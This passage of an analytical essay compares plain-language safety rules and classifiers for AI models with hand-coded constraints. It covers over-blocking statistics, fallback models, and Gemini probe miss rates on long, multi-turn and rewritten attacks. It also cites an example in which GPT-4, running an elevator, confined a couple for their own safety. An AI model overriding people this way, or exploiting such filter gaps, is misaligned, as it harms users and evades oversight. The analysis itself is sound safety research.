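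A plain-language rule can also cover an unlisted case and still lead to a bad decision. In a conversation included in the paper by He and colleagues, GPT-4 operated an elevator under Asimov's laws during a lockdown for a deadly virus. When a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety until a later prompt indicated that time had passed. The First Law forbids letting a human come to harm through inaction, so it can be read as supporting this decision, but most people would call it imprisonment. An ordinary elevator, which has no rule about epidemics, would have taken the couple to the lobby.

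### How quickly a rule can change

Developers label thousands of examples under a policy, and a traditional classifier learns from the labels. It never receives the policy itself, as OpenAI points out, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. gpt-oss-safeguard receives the policy along with the text it classifies, so an edit to the policy applies from the next decision. OpenAI uses an internal version, Safety Reasoner, and when it launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks.

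*OpenGuardrails* (2025) goes further and describes a platform for checking language models in which developers set the policy for each request. They choose which categories of content count as unsafe and set a threshold τ between 0 and 1. A children's game and a hospital could therefore use the same model under different rules.

Being able to change a rule quickly is a large gain over trained classifiers but hardly any gain over hand-coded constraints. Arkin's governor already allowed quick changes through each constraint's "active" flag, while Constitutional AI and the constitutional classifiers need retraining even though they start from plain language. How quickly a rule can change depends on whether the system reads it when deciding, not on whether it is written as a formula or a sentence.

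Writing rules in plain language lets more people change them. RoboGuard's team adapted it for a rescue robot by editing one written rule. To make the same change in a database of formulas, someone would need to know which statements the evidence generator could produce and how to combine them. However, a person who edits a plain-language rule has to find out what else the edit has changed.

### Five models and 56 rules

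Outsiders can read a constitution, but this helps them only if they can predict from it what the machine will do. He et al., most of them at Princeton University, tested how much different models agree on what a written rule requires.

They took 56 principles from a constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023 and rewrote each one as a requirement. For example, a principle about choosing the answer that most encourages freedom became "Your response must support and encourage freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood." Five open models, with between 27 billion and 70 billion parameters, then judged whether the answers in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy:

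D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of interpreters that reach judgment y. With yes-or-no judgments and base-2 logarithms, D is 0 when all five models agree, about 0.72 when they split four to one, and about 0.97 when they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, this happened in more than 85% of them. One requires the answer to recognize a right to universal equality and fair treatment, and the other requires it to indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit. A single dissent was enough to count, so the figures don't mean that the models were usually evenly split. Some of the disagreement probably comes from applying lofty rules to everyday chats, since it isn't obvious whether advice about a spreadsheet indicates a desire for humanity's benefit.

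But Anthropic used these kinds of rules, and its method draws principles at random without first checking whether they apply. A deployed system also usually relies on one model to read its rules. If that model is the one that disagrees with the other four, users get the minority reading, and a company that switches models may change what its rules mean in practice without editing the text. With a logic program, any correct interpreter gives the same answer for the same formula and facts.

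He and colleagues borrowed two remedies from courts, which have long dealt with ambiguous rules. The first is to tell every model how to interpret the rules. They wrote 12 strategies based on legal practice, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose, and tested them on the five most disputed rules, using 5,000 conversations. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models received no strategy. Many of the strategies reduced disagreement over a rule against making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

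He and colleagues also argue that disagreement (D) cannot rise when the set of permitted interpretations shrinks, but it sometimes can. If ten of twelve interpreters say yes and two say no, D is 0.65. If a restriction leaves one interpreter on each side, D rises to 1. To lower disagreement, a strategy has to remove the right interpretations, and only testing can show whether it does.

The second remedy is to rewrite the rule. One model proposed new wordings, and another acted as 12 interpreters by being prompted with each of the 12 strategies in turn. The researchers searched for wordings that led these interpreters to agree, using either repeated prompting or reinforcement learning that also penalized large edits. The table shows the entropy on 5,000 conversations not used in the search.

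| Original requirement, shortened | Before | Revised requirement, shortened | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | Do not promote or condone them | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | 0.345 | Do not infringe them | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.051 |
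| Minimize overall threats to humanity | 0.413 | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | 0.337 | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.016 |

These small edits produce big reductions, but the first three turn a duty into a ban. Interpreters can argue about whether a soup recipe meets a rule to oppose torture, but it plainly meets a rule against promoting torture. Much of the new agreement may therefore come from the rules requiring less. Most of the seven people who compared the versions found no substantial change in meaning, but a model that answers a question about slavery without criticising slavery could comply with the new rule and break the old one.

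The 12 interpreters were also a single model with different prompts, so their agreement doesn't show that five different models would agree. He and colleagues acknowledge that a more consistent rule may still not be what its writer intended. They also note that legislators sometimes leave a law vague on purpose, so that it can adapt or get enough votes to pass.

Hand-coding doesn't remove this ambiguity, since two programmers given the law on cultural property could choose different distances for "near a landmark". But they would choose before the mission, and an inspector could find the number they chose. A model applying a rule in plain language interprets "near" again for each case.

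### How wording changes the result

If small edits matter this much, the writers of a constitution need to know which wordings work. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 185 principles and 1,800 conversations in which people had chosen between two answers. They then had a small model, Llama-3-8B, choose between the same answers using one principle at a time, which gave 333,000 comparisons with the human choices.

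The model's choice matched the human one 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best principle reached 62.5% and the worst 51.1%. Positively worded principles ("choose the response that is most reliable") did better than negative ones ("least unreliable"), with an odds ratio of 1.27. Kyrychenko and colleagues say this made a match 27% more likely, which overstates the difference. If a negative principle matched people 55% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.27 would put a positive one at about 61%. Principles about behaviour did slightly better than those about character.

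The researchers then fine-tuned a similar model on choices made under 58 of Anthropic's principles and compared its answers with those of the untuned model. They used Llama-3-8B to judge which answer followed each principle better. This time, the tuned model did better on negatively worded principles, which accounted for eight of its ten best results, while positively worded ones accounted for eight of its ten worst. The tuned model won 63% of comparisons on avoiding aggression and only 25% on putting humanity first.

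Averaged over all 58 principles, the tuned model won 45.5% of comparisons, so the judge rated it slightly worse at following its own constitution than a model that had never been trained on it. Yet it did clearly better on separate safety tests, where its score rose from 0.447 to 0.580 for resisting jailbreaks and from 0.493 to 0.700 for resisting misuse. Either training on the principles made the model safer without getting it to follow most of them closely, or the judge was poor at recognising when a model followed them. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the judge matched human choices only 57.8% of the time.

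The principles of universal equality and humanity's benefit caused problems in both studies. The Princeton study's five models disagreed most about these two, and both were among the ten principles on which the tuned model did worst. The results differ on the rule against making assumptions about the user, which also caused much disagreement among the five models but on which the tuned model did well. Still, both results favour specific bans over general aspirations. A ban is easier to check because the model only has to look for something that shouldn't be there. Arkin's prohibitions have the same form, so the written rules that models apply most consistently are also the ones most like hand-coded constraints.

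### Models that read a policy when they decide

The Princeton researchers asked general models to judge compliance, whereas OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard for this job, in versions with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. OpenAI developed the approach by rewarding a model for matching experts' judgments under a written policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) gives the results of three tests. In the first, the model received several policies at once and had to label the text correctly under every one. The other two use public collections of text and are scored by F1, which falls as false positives or false negatives increase.

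| Model | Correct under every policy | Moderation set from 2022 (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The 46.3% understates how often the model applies a single policy correctly, because one wrong label out of several counts as a complete failure. If each text came with five policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would score about 47%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies, so outsiders can't work out the error rate for a single policy. The most informative comparison is in the last row, where practice at applying policies raised the same model's score from 32.5% to 46.3%.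 Following a written policy is therefore partly a skill that models can learn.

OpenAI reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering one for more complex risks. Reading a policy also takes time and computing power. In some recent launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of OpenAI's total computation. OpenAI therefore often runs small, fast classifiers first and sends only the relevant text to Safety Reasoner, much as Anthropic's two-stage classifiers do.

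*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce the delay by arranging policies in a tree. Its model finds the policy that applies and then judges the case under it. In the developers' own tests on 7,033 cases, the model took an average of 58 milliseconds, judged safety correctly 93.7% of the time and found the right place in the tree 93.1% of the time. Arkin's governor couldn't look in the wrong place because it tested every active prohibition. That is practical with a few dozen formulas but takes a lot of computation with hundreds of pages of policy.

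When a model blocks something, its operator will want to know which rule was responsible, but some guard models return only a yes or no. The model in *AdaGuard* (2026) writes an analysis and then lists the rules it judges the case to have broken. This is more useful to someone who has to fix a policy or answer an appeal, but the list is itself a prediction and can be wrong even when the verdict is right. Written reasoning can also be wrong. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can contain invented content, including language that doesn't reflect the policy it received, so an operator might read a clear explanation based on a rule that isn't in the policy.

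### The case for executable rules

A program that executes a rule can give a definite record. Wiles (2026) argues in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that people can govern a machine without understanding its reasoning, provided they state what it must, may and must not do and can check whether it complied. Wiles's example is Fluffy, an imaginary robot guard dog whose contract is also part of its code. Fluffy must stop anyone who comes within 100 metres of the home at night, must stay within 200 metres of it, and may use its taser. The program returns an obligation to stop a person who is 80 metres away at night, and a violation if Fluffy is 250 metres from home.

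A hand-coded program always gives the same output for the same inputs, and people can test the boundary cases before anyone buys the dog. If the rules are simple enough, they can also prove how the program will behave in every case, as Dennis and Fisher did for an aircraft's choice among emergency plans. Nobody can prove this for a language model reading a sentence. Tests can show how often the model goes wrong on the cases tested, but not what it will do with a new one.

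The approach also works beyond toy examples. Wiles builds on DAPRECO, a database that encodes parts of the European Union's data protection law as 271 obligations, 76 permissions and 619 rules about what counts as what. Wiles thinks much of the law on tax, financial regulation, data protection and the operation of machines could be executable. The terms "reasonable" and "good faith" are hard to encode because their writers meant them to stay open to interpretation.

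The cost is in writing the formulas. One mild sentence, that people who aren't wearing a tie or are blond ought to leave the room, needs a formula with eight variables once it includes times and events. Wiles asked GPT-4 to translate this sentence and three others into code. Three of the four translations ran, looked right and were wrong:

- The rule about ties ordered everyone out of the room, including Alice, who was wearing a tie and wasn't blond.
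- A rule about managers' secretaries gave duties to the secretary of anyone at all, although GPT-4's own comment in the code expected the opposite.
- A rule that satellites must stay 200 kilometres from the International Space Station measured distance along the ground, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station counted as zero kilometres away.

Wiles accepted all three at the time and found the errors only while preparing the paper. Four sentences from one session with a January 2024 model can't establish an error rate, and current models would surely do better. But errors of this kind are dangerous because nothing crashes to reveal them. RoboGuard relies on the same sort of translation while the robot is working.

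Even Wiles's own translation departs from the English. The contract lets Fluffy use its taser unconditionally, but the code allows this only if a further condition is true, and doesn't define that condition. Wiles also writes that every evaluation records which rules fired and on what facts, but the published outputs name the obligation and the person without the distance or hour that triggered it. Both problems would be easy to fix, and a reader can find them in a few lines of code. It would be much harder to find an equally small gap between a sentence and a language model's interpretation of it.

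### Telling cases apart

Fluffy's code relies on separate software to detect people. In the demonstration, this was a face detector running on Wiles's webcam. Arkin's team had likewise assumed that other software would eventually distinguish fighters from civilians. Wiles describes a similar division in tax software, where the arithmetic is reliable and most of the cheating happens when people sort real events into accounting categories. Nearly two-thirds of the rules in DAPRECO are about what belongs in which category, so much of the work is classification even in a field that suits code.

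Plain-language systems use a learned model to judge which requests a rule covers. This is an advance for text, because no programmer has written a formula that separates a question about arson from one about fire investigation, and trained classifiers now do so fairly well. Developers can also measure the classifiers' errors and reduce them with better examples. The 2009 governor had no comparable component whose errors anyone could measure.

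But however well the model understands a rule, it can use only the evidence it receives. A chemistry student and a poisoner may type the same question, and an image of a person doesn't show what they intend to do. For an armed robot, then, the step has mostly moved from an assumption about future sensors to a trained network that few people can inspect. For a chatbot, it is partly solved, in cases where the words show the difference.

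This suggests choosing the form of each rule by what the machine can detect. A machine can enforce a limit of 200 metres from home by checking its position against that limit, and a language model would only add ways for the rule to fail. No similar measurement can detect serious help to a poisoner, so a hand-coded rule against it would have to call a learned classifier anyway.

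## Where filters block too much and where they miss

Every filter needs a default for cases that no rule clearly covers. Arkin's governor blocks an attack unless an obligation requires it, so the robot usually holds fire in situations its programmers never considered. A classifier passes text unless the score is too high, so an unfamiliar request often gets an answer.

These defaults reflect the harm each kind of mistake can do. If the governor wrongly blocks an attack, an enemy may escape and kill someone later, but the commander can often try again, while nobody can undo a wrongful shot. Almost every exchange with a chatbot is harmless, so a filter that needed a reason to allow each answer would block questions about recipes and spreadsheets. A single harmful answer that gets through may also do little damage, if Sharma and colleagues are right that a novice building a weapon needs detailed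 help at many steps.

For a dangerous subject, developers can reverse the default and block doubtful requests, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of requests that the company blocked even though it knew they were probably harmless. A request about cybersecurity had to look very clearly safe to get through. In biology, the company went further and blocked almost every query at launch, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The filters for these subjects treated a doubtful request much as the governor treats a doubtful target, and for a similar reason, since Anthropic thought that missing a harmful request could be catastrophic. Blocking also disrupted users less than it might seem, because a weaker model could answer instead.

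### The arithmetic of rare harm

Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 exchanges, 20 of them harmful, and its filter catches 18 of those. These numbers are invented, but the two flag rates in the table, 0.05% and 0.38%, are the ones Anthropic reported for different versions of its classifiers.

| | Filter flags 0.05% | Filter flags 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanges flagged | 500 | 3,800 |
| Harmful exchanges caught | 18 | 18 |
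| Harmful exchanges missed | 2 | 2 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | 482 | 3,782 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 3.6% | 0.5% |

Even with the first filter, about 27 of every 28 flagged exchanges are harmless. If it also caught the two harmful exchanges it misses, 480 of its 500 flags would still be wrong. For half its flags to be correct, it could flag only 18 harmless exchanges in the million, about one twenty-seventh as many as it does now.

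A single flag is therefore poor evidence against the person who triggered it. If every exchange came from a different user, a company that banned everyone its filter flagged would ban 482 innocent people and 18 dangerous ones. A second check or a more cautious answer is a more sensible response to a flag.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a robot's controller proposes 100 attacks, 20 of them unlawful, and the governor blocks 18 of those along with 10 of the 80 lawful ones. It wrongly blocks 12.5% of lawful attacks, about 260 times the rate at which the first chatbot filter flags harmless exchanges. Yet 18 of its 28 blocks are correct, a larger share than for the chatbot filter, because unlawful proposals are common in this example while harmful exchanges are very rare.

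The total number of flags is also almost no help in estimating misses. A filter that caught only two of the 20 harmful exchanges could still flag 500 exchanges in total, and its flag rate would look just as good.

False alarms also tend to affect the same people. Suppose that 10,000 of the million exchanges are about microbiology, and that 400 of the 482 false alarms occur in them. The filter then wrongly flags 4% of microbiologists' exchanges and fewer than one in 10,000 of everyone else's, although the average is 0.05%.

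### What users get when a filter fires

Anthropic's recent public models usually hand a flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. The table combines two Anthropic help pages, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, with a news report on the latest version, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

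| Model in use | Who answers a flagged security request | Who answers a flagged biology request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Opus 4.8 | No switch for biology |

Anthropic's apps notify the user of the switch and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead. Opus 5 and 5.5 block some requests with no fallback, such as attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, which a competitor could use to train a copy.

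A refusal is a veto, whereas a fallback is closer to replanning, except that a less capable model handles the request. That model can do so safely because it would be less useful to an attacker. Similarly, when Arkin's collateral damage estimator rejects the most effective weapon, it tries the next one.

The classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memory, files and web search results, so a user can trigger a switch with text they never typed and may have no idea what caused it. Users may also have to pay for requests that are blocked by mistake. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those flagged for biology, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, but it doesn't charge for security requests blocked at that point. Anthropic says the categories it charges for have its lowest false-positive rates,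 which implies that its security filters have a higher rate.

OpenAI also uses topic to decide which exchanges need a closer look. Cunningham and colleagues describe a two-tier system in which a fast classifier determines whether content is related to biology, and only related content goes to a second check that uses more compute. When Fable 5 launched, by contrast, a biology question was usually enough to send the user to another model.

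Fallbacks make over-refusal harder for outsiders to measure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of Fable 5, reports that Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts in Anthropic's apps. The programming tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log instead of in the answer. Through the API, the interface that lets other software use the model, flagged prompts were refused unless the tester had enabled a fallback. A tester who counted refusals in Claude Code could therefore find none and attribute Opus's answers to Fable 5.

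A comparison with Claude Mythos 5.2, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but more permissive safeguards, avoids this problem. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The loss of 0.7 percentage points is small, but it is an average across many sciences, much like a figure for overall traffic, so the loss for a virologist could be much larger.

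### Complaints about Claude Fable 5

At the launch on 9 June, Anthropic said it had tuned Fable 5's safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. On average, they triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This isn't directly comparable with a rate of 0.05% per query, because a session can include many queries. If each query had a 0.1% chance of being flagged, a session of 50 queries would have about a 5% chance of at least one flag.

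Complaints began almost immediately. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a backlash from AI researchers when they learned that Fable 5 would pass questions in areas such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity to an earlier model. Another news report, *It blocked us at 'hello'*, described what happened to Mike Famulare, a principal research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. He wrote that Claude Code switched him to Opus 4.8 on the first turn of essentially every session, including one in which he had typed only "hello!" and the model had no code or files in its context. A greeting isn't dangerous, so the classifier may have reacted to other input, such as stored memory, or it may have malfunctioned.

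Anthropic acknowledged that many users found the safeguards too broad, but presented this as a sign that they were strong. Complaints about false alarms are weak evidence of that. In the invented example, the filter with 3,800 flags would annoy far more people than the one with 500, even though both miss the same two harmful exchanges. The thousands of hours of red teaming that Anthropic cites in the same post are much better evidence.

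A highly visible miss can push a company towards blocking more even when the miss does little harm. After Amazon researchers reported a way past Fable 5's security safeguards, the US government put export controls on the model on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone until 1 July. The researchers' report included one working demonstration of an attack, and Anthropic found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce it. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

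In a follow-up post, Anthropic set out what the security classifiers are meant to block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), developing exploits | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
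| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find, scanning public systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, security training | Allow |

This over-blocking is of two kinds. If the filter blocks a programmer who is fixing an ordinary bug, it has misapplied the rule, and better training should help. If it blocks a security firm that is testing a client's network with permission, it has applied the rule correctly, but the rule is too broad for that firm. More accurate training would make the filter block the firm more consistently. The distinction may also partly explain Anthropic's claim that false positives are rarer in biology, since blocking a virologist needn't count as a mistake if the policy was to block virology.

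Some of these categories also depend on facts that aren't in the request. Anthropic wants to block searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find, but allow searches for many of the flaws those models can find. Neither the user nor the filter can tell which kind of flaw a piece of code contains until somebody has looked. The boundary also moves whenever another company releases a better model.

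In August, Anthropic tried to make the biology rule less broad. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. People could expect far fewer interruptions when they asked about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the filter, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development.

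Anthropic argued that without the original block, it would have had to delay the whole model by weeks or months. It also argued that dangerous and useful biology can closely resemble each other. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. This is a fair defence of caution, but the block mainly affected one profession. *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Anthropic designed proteins with both Mythos and Opus models while its most capable model blocked life-science research tasks.

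Security users had similar trouble with Fable 5.1, released in September. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Mythos 5.2 scova più bug* ("Claude Mythos 5.2 finds more bugs") describes how the system flagged a request to log in to a cloud server as high-risk and diverted it to Opus 4.8, although Fable had set up the cloud account.

Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. Help Net Security reports that in Anthropic's early testing it produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, including drops of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two subjects accounted for nearly all the blocks, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity. Because harmful requests are probably rare, most of the eliminated blocks were probably false alarms. But the count can't show whether the new filter misses more harmful requests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but only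 adversarial testing could establish that.

### Exemptions for vetted users

A criminal and a security firm can make the same request to break into a network. As Anthropic puts it, the question is "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" No classifier can reliably determine this from text alone, because a criminal can claim to be authorised.

Anthropic's answer is to check the user separately. Organisations can apply for Mythos through two schemes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The cyber scheme also offers advanced security capabilities on Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1.

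Making the filter more permissive only for approved users can reduce their false alarms without loosening it for everyone else, which moving a threshold can't do. But an approved company may employ a dishonest person, or somebody may steal its password. Anthropic therefore requires Mythos users to let it keep their data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Students and independent researchers may also find it harder to get approval than large companies.

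The nearest counterpart to verification in Arkin's design is the two-person override, but an override covers one attack at a time, while verification gives an organisation standing permission for a whole field of work. Requiring two people to approve each attack is reasonable, but a security team that sends thousands of requests a day couldn't work that way.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has published more detail than Anthropic about false alarms on difficult harmless requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested filters that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its probe, like the one in Anthropic's final system, uses the activations of the model it guards, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Google probe checks only what the user sends.

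The researchers measured two kinds of false alarm separately. *Overtriggering* means flagging ordinary requests unrelated to attacks. The other kind is flagging *hard negatives*, which are harmless security requests that resemble attacks, such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach happened or a request to review code for weaknesses. Security experts chose and labelled the short hard negatives.

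The table compares three filters. The first is Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the request. The second is the probe the researchers selected for further experiments. The third is an older, simpler probe that averages its score over the whole text.

| Test material | Error counted | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | Selected probe | Averaging probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% |
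| Hard harmless security requests | Flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% | 11.4% |
| Hard harmless security conversations | Flagged | 19.7% | 11.5% | 8.2% |
| Very long harmless prompts | Flagged | 0.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| Short attacks | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% | 13.7% |
| Attacks developed over a conversation | Missed | 13.5% | 26.3% | 63.3% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | Missed | 6.1% | 3.0% | 99.1% |

The selected probe flagged hard harmless requests about ten times as often as ordinary coding requests. The filter would therefore obstruct a security student far more than its overall false-positive rate suggests. The figures for harmless conversations are rough. They are all consistent with a sample of 61 conversations. If that was the sample size, 11.5% is only seven conversations, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 22%.

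Kramár and colleagues accepted this unequal burden when they chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of the error rates. The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary requests (overtriggering), 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. An extra percentage point of overtriggering therefore counts as much as ten extra points of missed attacks or 25 extra points of false alarms on hard negatives. They explain that ordinary users should almost never be flagged, but that occasionally flagging a harmless security request is acceptable.

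Because harmful exchanges are rare, the formula's weights penalize missed attacks more heavily than they seem to. At the invented rate of 20 harmful exchanges in a million, one percentage point of false alarms is about 10,000 blocked requests, and ten points of misses is two missed attacks. The formula weighs these equally, so it treats one missed attack as being as bad as 5,000 harmless requests blocked. Somebody had to make that judgment, just as somebody had to fill in Arkin's table of how much collateral damage was acceptable for each target. The formula is useful because outsiders can see the judgment and argue with it.

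Combining the probe with Flash gave the best results. The system lets a request through if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and leaves the cases in between to Flash. In Anthropic's two-stage system, by contrast, the first stage can't block anything by itself. When Flash handled about 8% of requests, the combination had a lower weighted error than either filter alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of using Flash every time, but the margins of error were wide.

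Claims about probes used alone need more care. In Kramár and colleagues' main results, one probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, compared with 2.04% for Flash and 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although they write that it outperforms all the language models they tested. Its advantage is that it costs less to run. If the selected probe acted alone at the tested threshold, it would wrongly flag 0.7% of ordinary coding requests, or about 7,000 per million.

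Google used these findings when it deployed probes to protect Gemini. The researchers say the techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the filter. For example, the selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another Gemini model had rewritten, and Flash missed 21% of them.

### Why filters miss

Users complain when a chatbot filter blocks a harmless request, but attackers who get a useful answer have good reason not to report it. Public reports therefore describe many more false alarms than misses, regardless of how often each occurs. With an armed robot, a wrongful attack is the more serious error and is easier to discover, because it leaves bodies and often witnesses.

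One common cause of misses is input unlike the training data. Kramár and colleagues tested a type of probe that learns how much weight to give each part of a text. When trained only on short prompts, it missed 87.9% of attacks in very long prompts. It missed only 1.3% after training that included long prompts, but this training cost 22 times as much.

The averaging probe did even worse on long prompts because a long harmless passage can outweigh a short harmful one. Suppose 100 words score 5 each, another 900,000 score −0.1 each, and anything above 0 counts as harmful. The average is about −0.099, so the filter lets the prompt through. The selected probe instead calculates a weighted average for every stretch of ten tokens and uses the highest, which catches the short passage. A variant that went further and relied on the highest-scoring single tokens missed none of the attacks in long prompts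 but flagged 44% of the harmless ones.

The equivalent for a governor is a situation that no programmer foresaw, such as the army lorries full of paintings. A programmer can fix the gap by adding a constraint, much as a developer can add training examples. Unfamiliar text can also cause false alarms, as when an early version of HaloGuard flagged a Chinese sentence about the weather.

Some attacks develop over a conversation in which each message may be acceptable on its own. The selected probe missed 26.3% of these attacks, about three times its miss rate for short ones, even though its training data included such conversations. Flash had the same miss rate as the probe on short attacks but did much better on conversations, perhaps because a full language model is better at following how a request develops.

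Arkin's governor has the same weakness because it evaluates each proposed attack separately. Suppose a robot attacks ten convoys, each with a military necessity of 2, and each attack causes the low collateral damage that this level allows. The governor permits all ten, although a commander who saw the total civilian deaths might have stopped after the third. The guilt variable in Arkin's wider design keeps a running total, but only of violations, and none of these attacks counts as a violation. Winfield's hesitating robot failed for a related reason, because it chose again at every moment.

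A filter may also judge part of an exchange without the context needed to understand it. Anthropic's first output classifier checked answers without the questions, and Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with one that reads both. Missing context can also cause false alarms. For example, a request to log in to a server looks more suspicious if the filter ignores who set up the account.

The robot mediator for Parkinson's patients has the same weakness because its yelling rule measures only the patient's voice. If a caregiver quietly insults the patient and the patient shouts back, the governor misses the insult and tells the patient to calm down. The rule works as designed, but its input leaves out the cause of the shouting. More evidence would help here, though each new source also brings new errors, as when a chatbot's filter reacts to an old file unrelated to the user's question.

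Finally, the surrounding software may fail to carry out a correct decision. In Anthropic's first red-teaming programme, a programming error let text through after the classifier had flagged it. Arkin's override has a similar flaw, because it can turn a later refusal by the governor into permission to fire. Better rules or training data wouldn't fix these faults, and testing the classifier or the rule interpreter alone wouldn't find them, because they occur after each has given the right answer.
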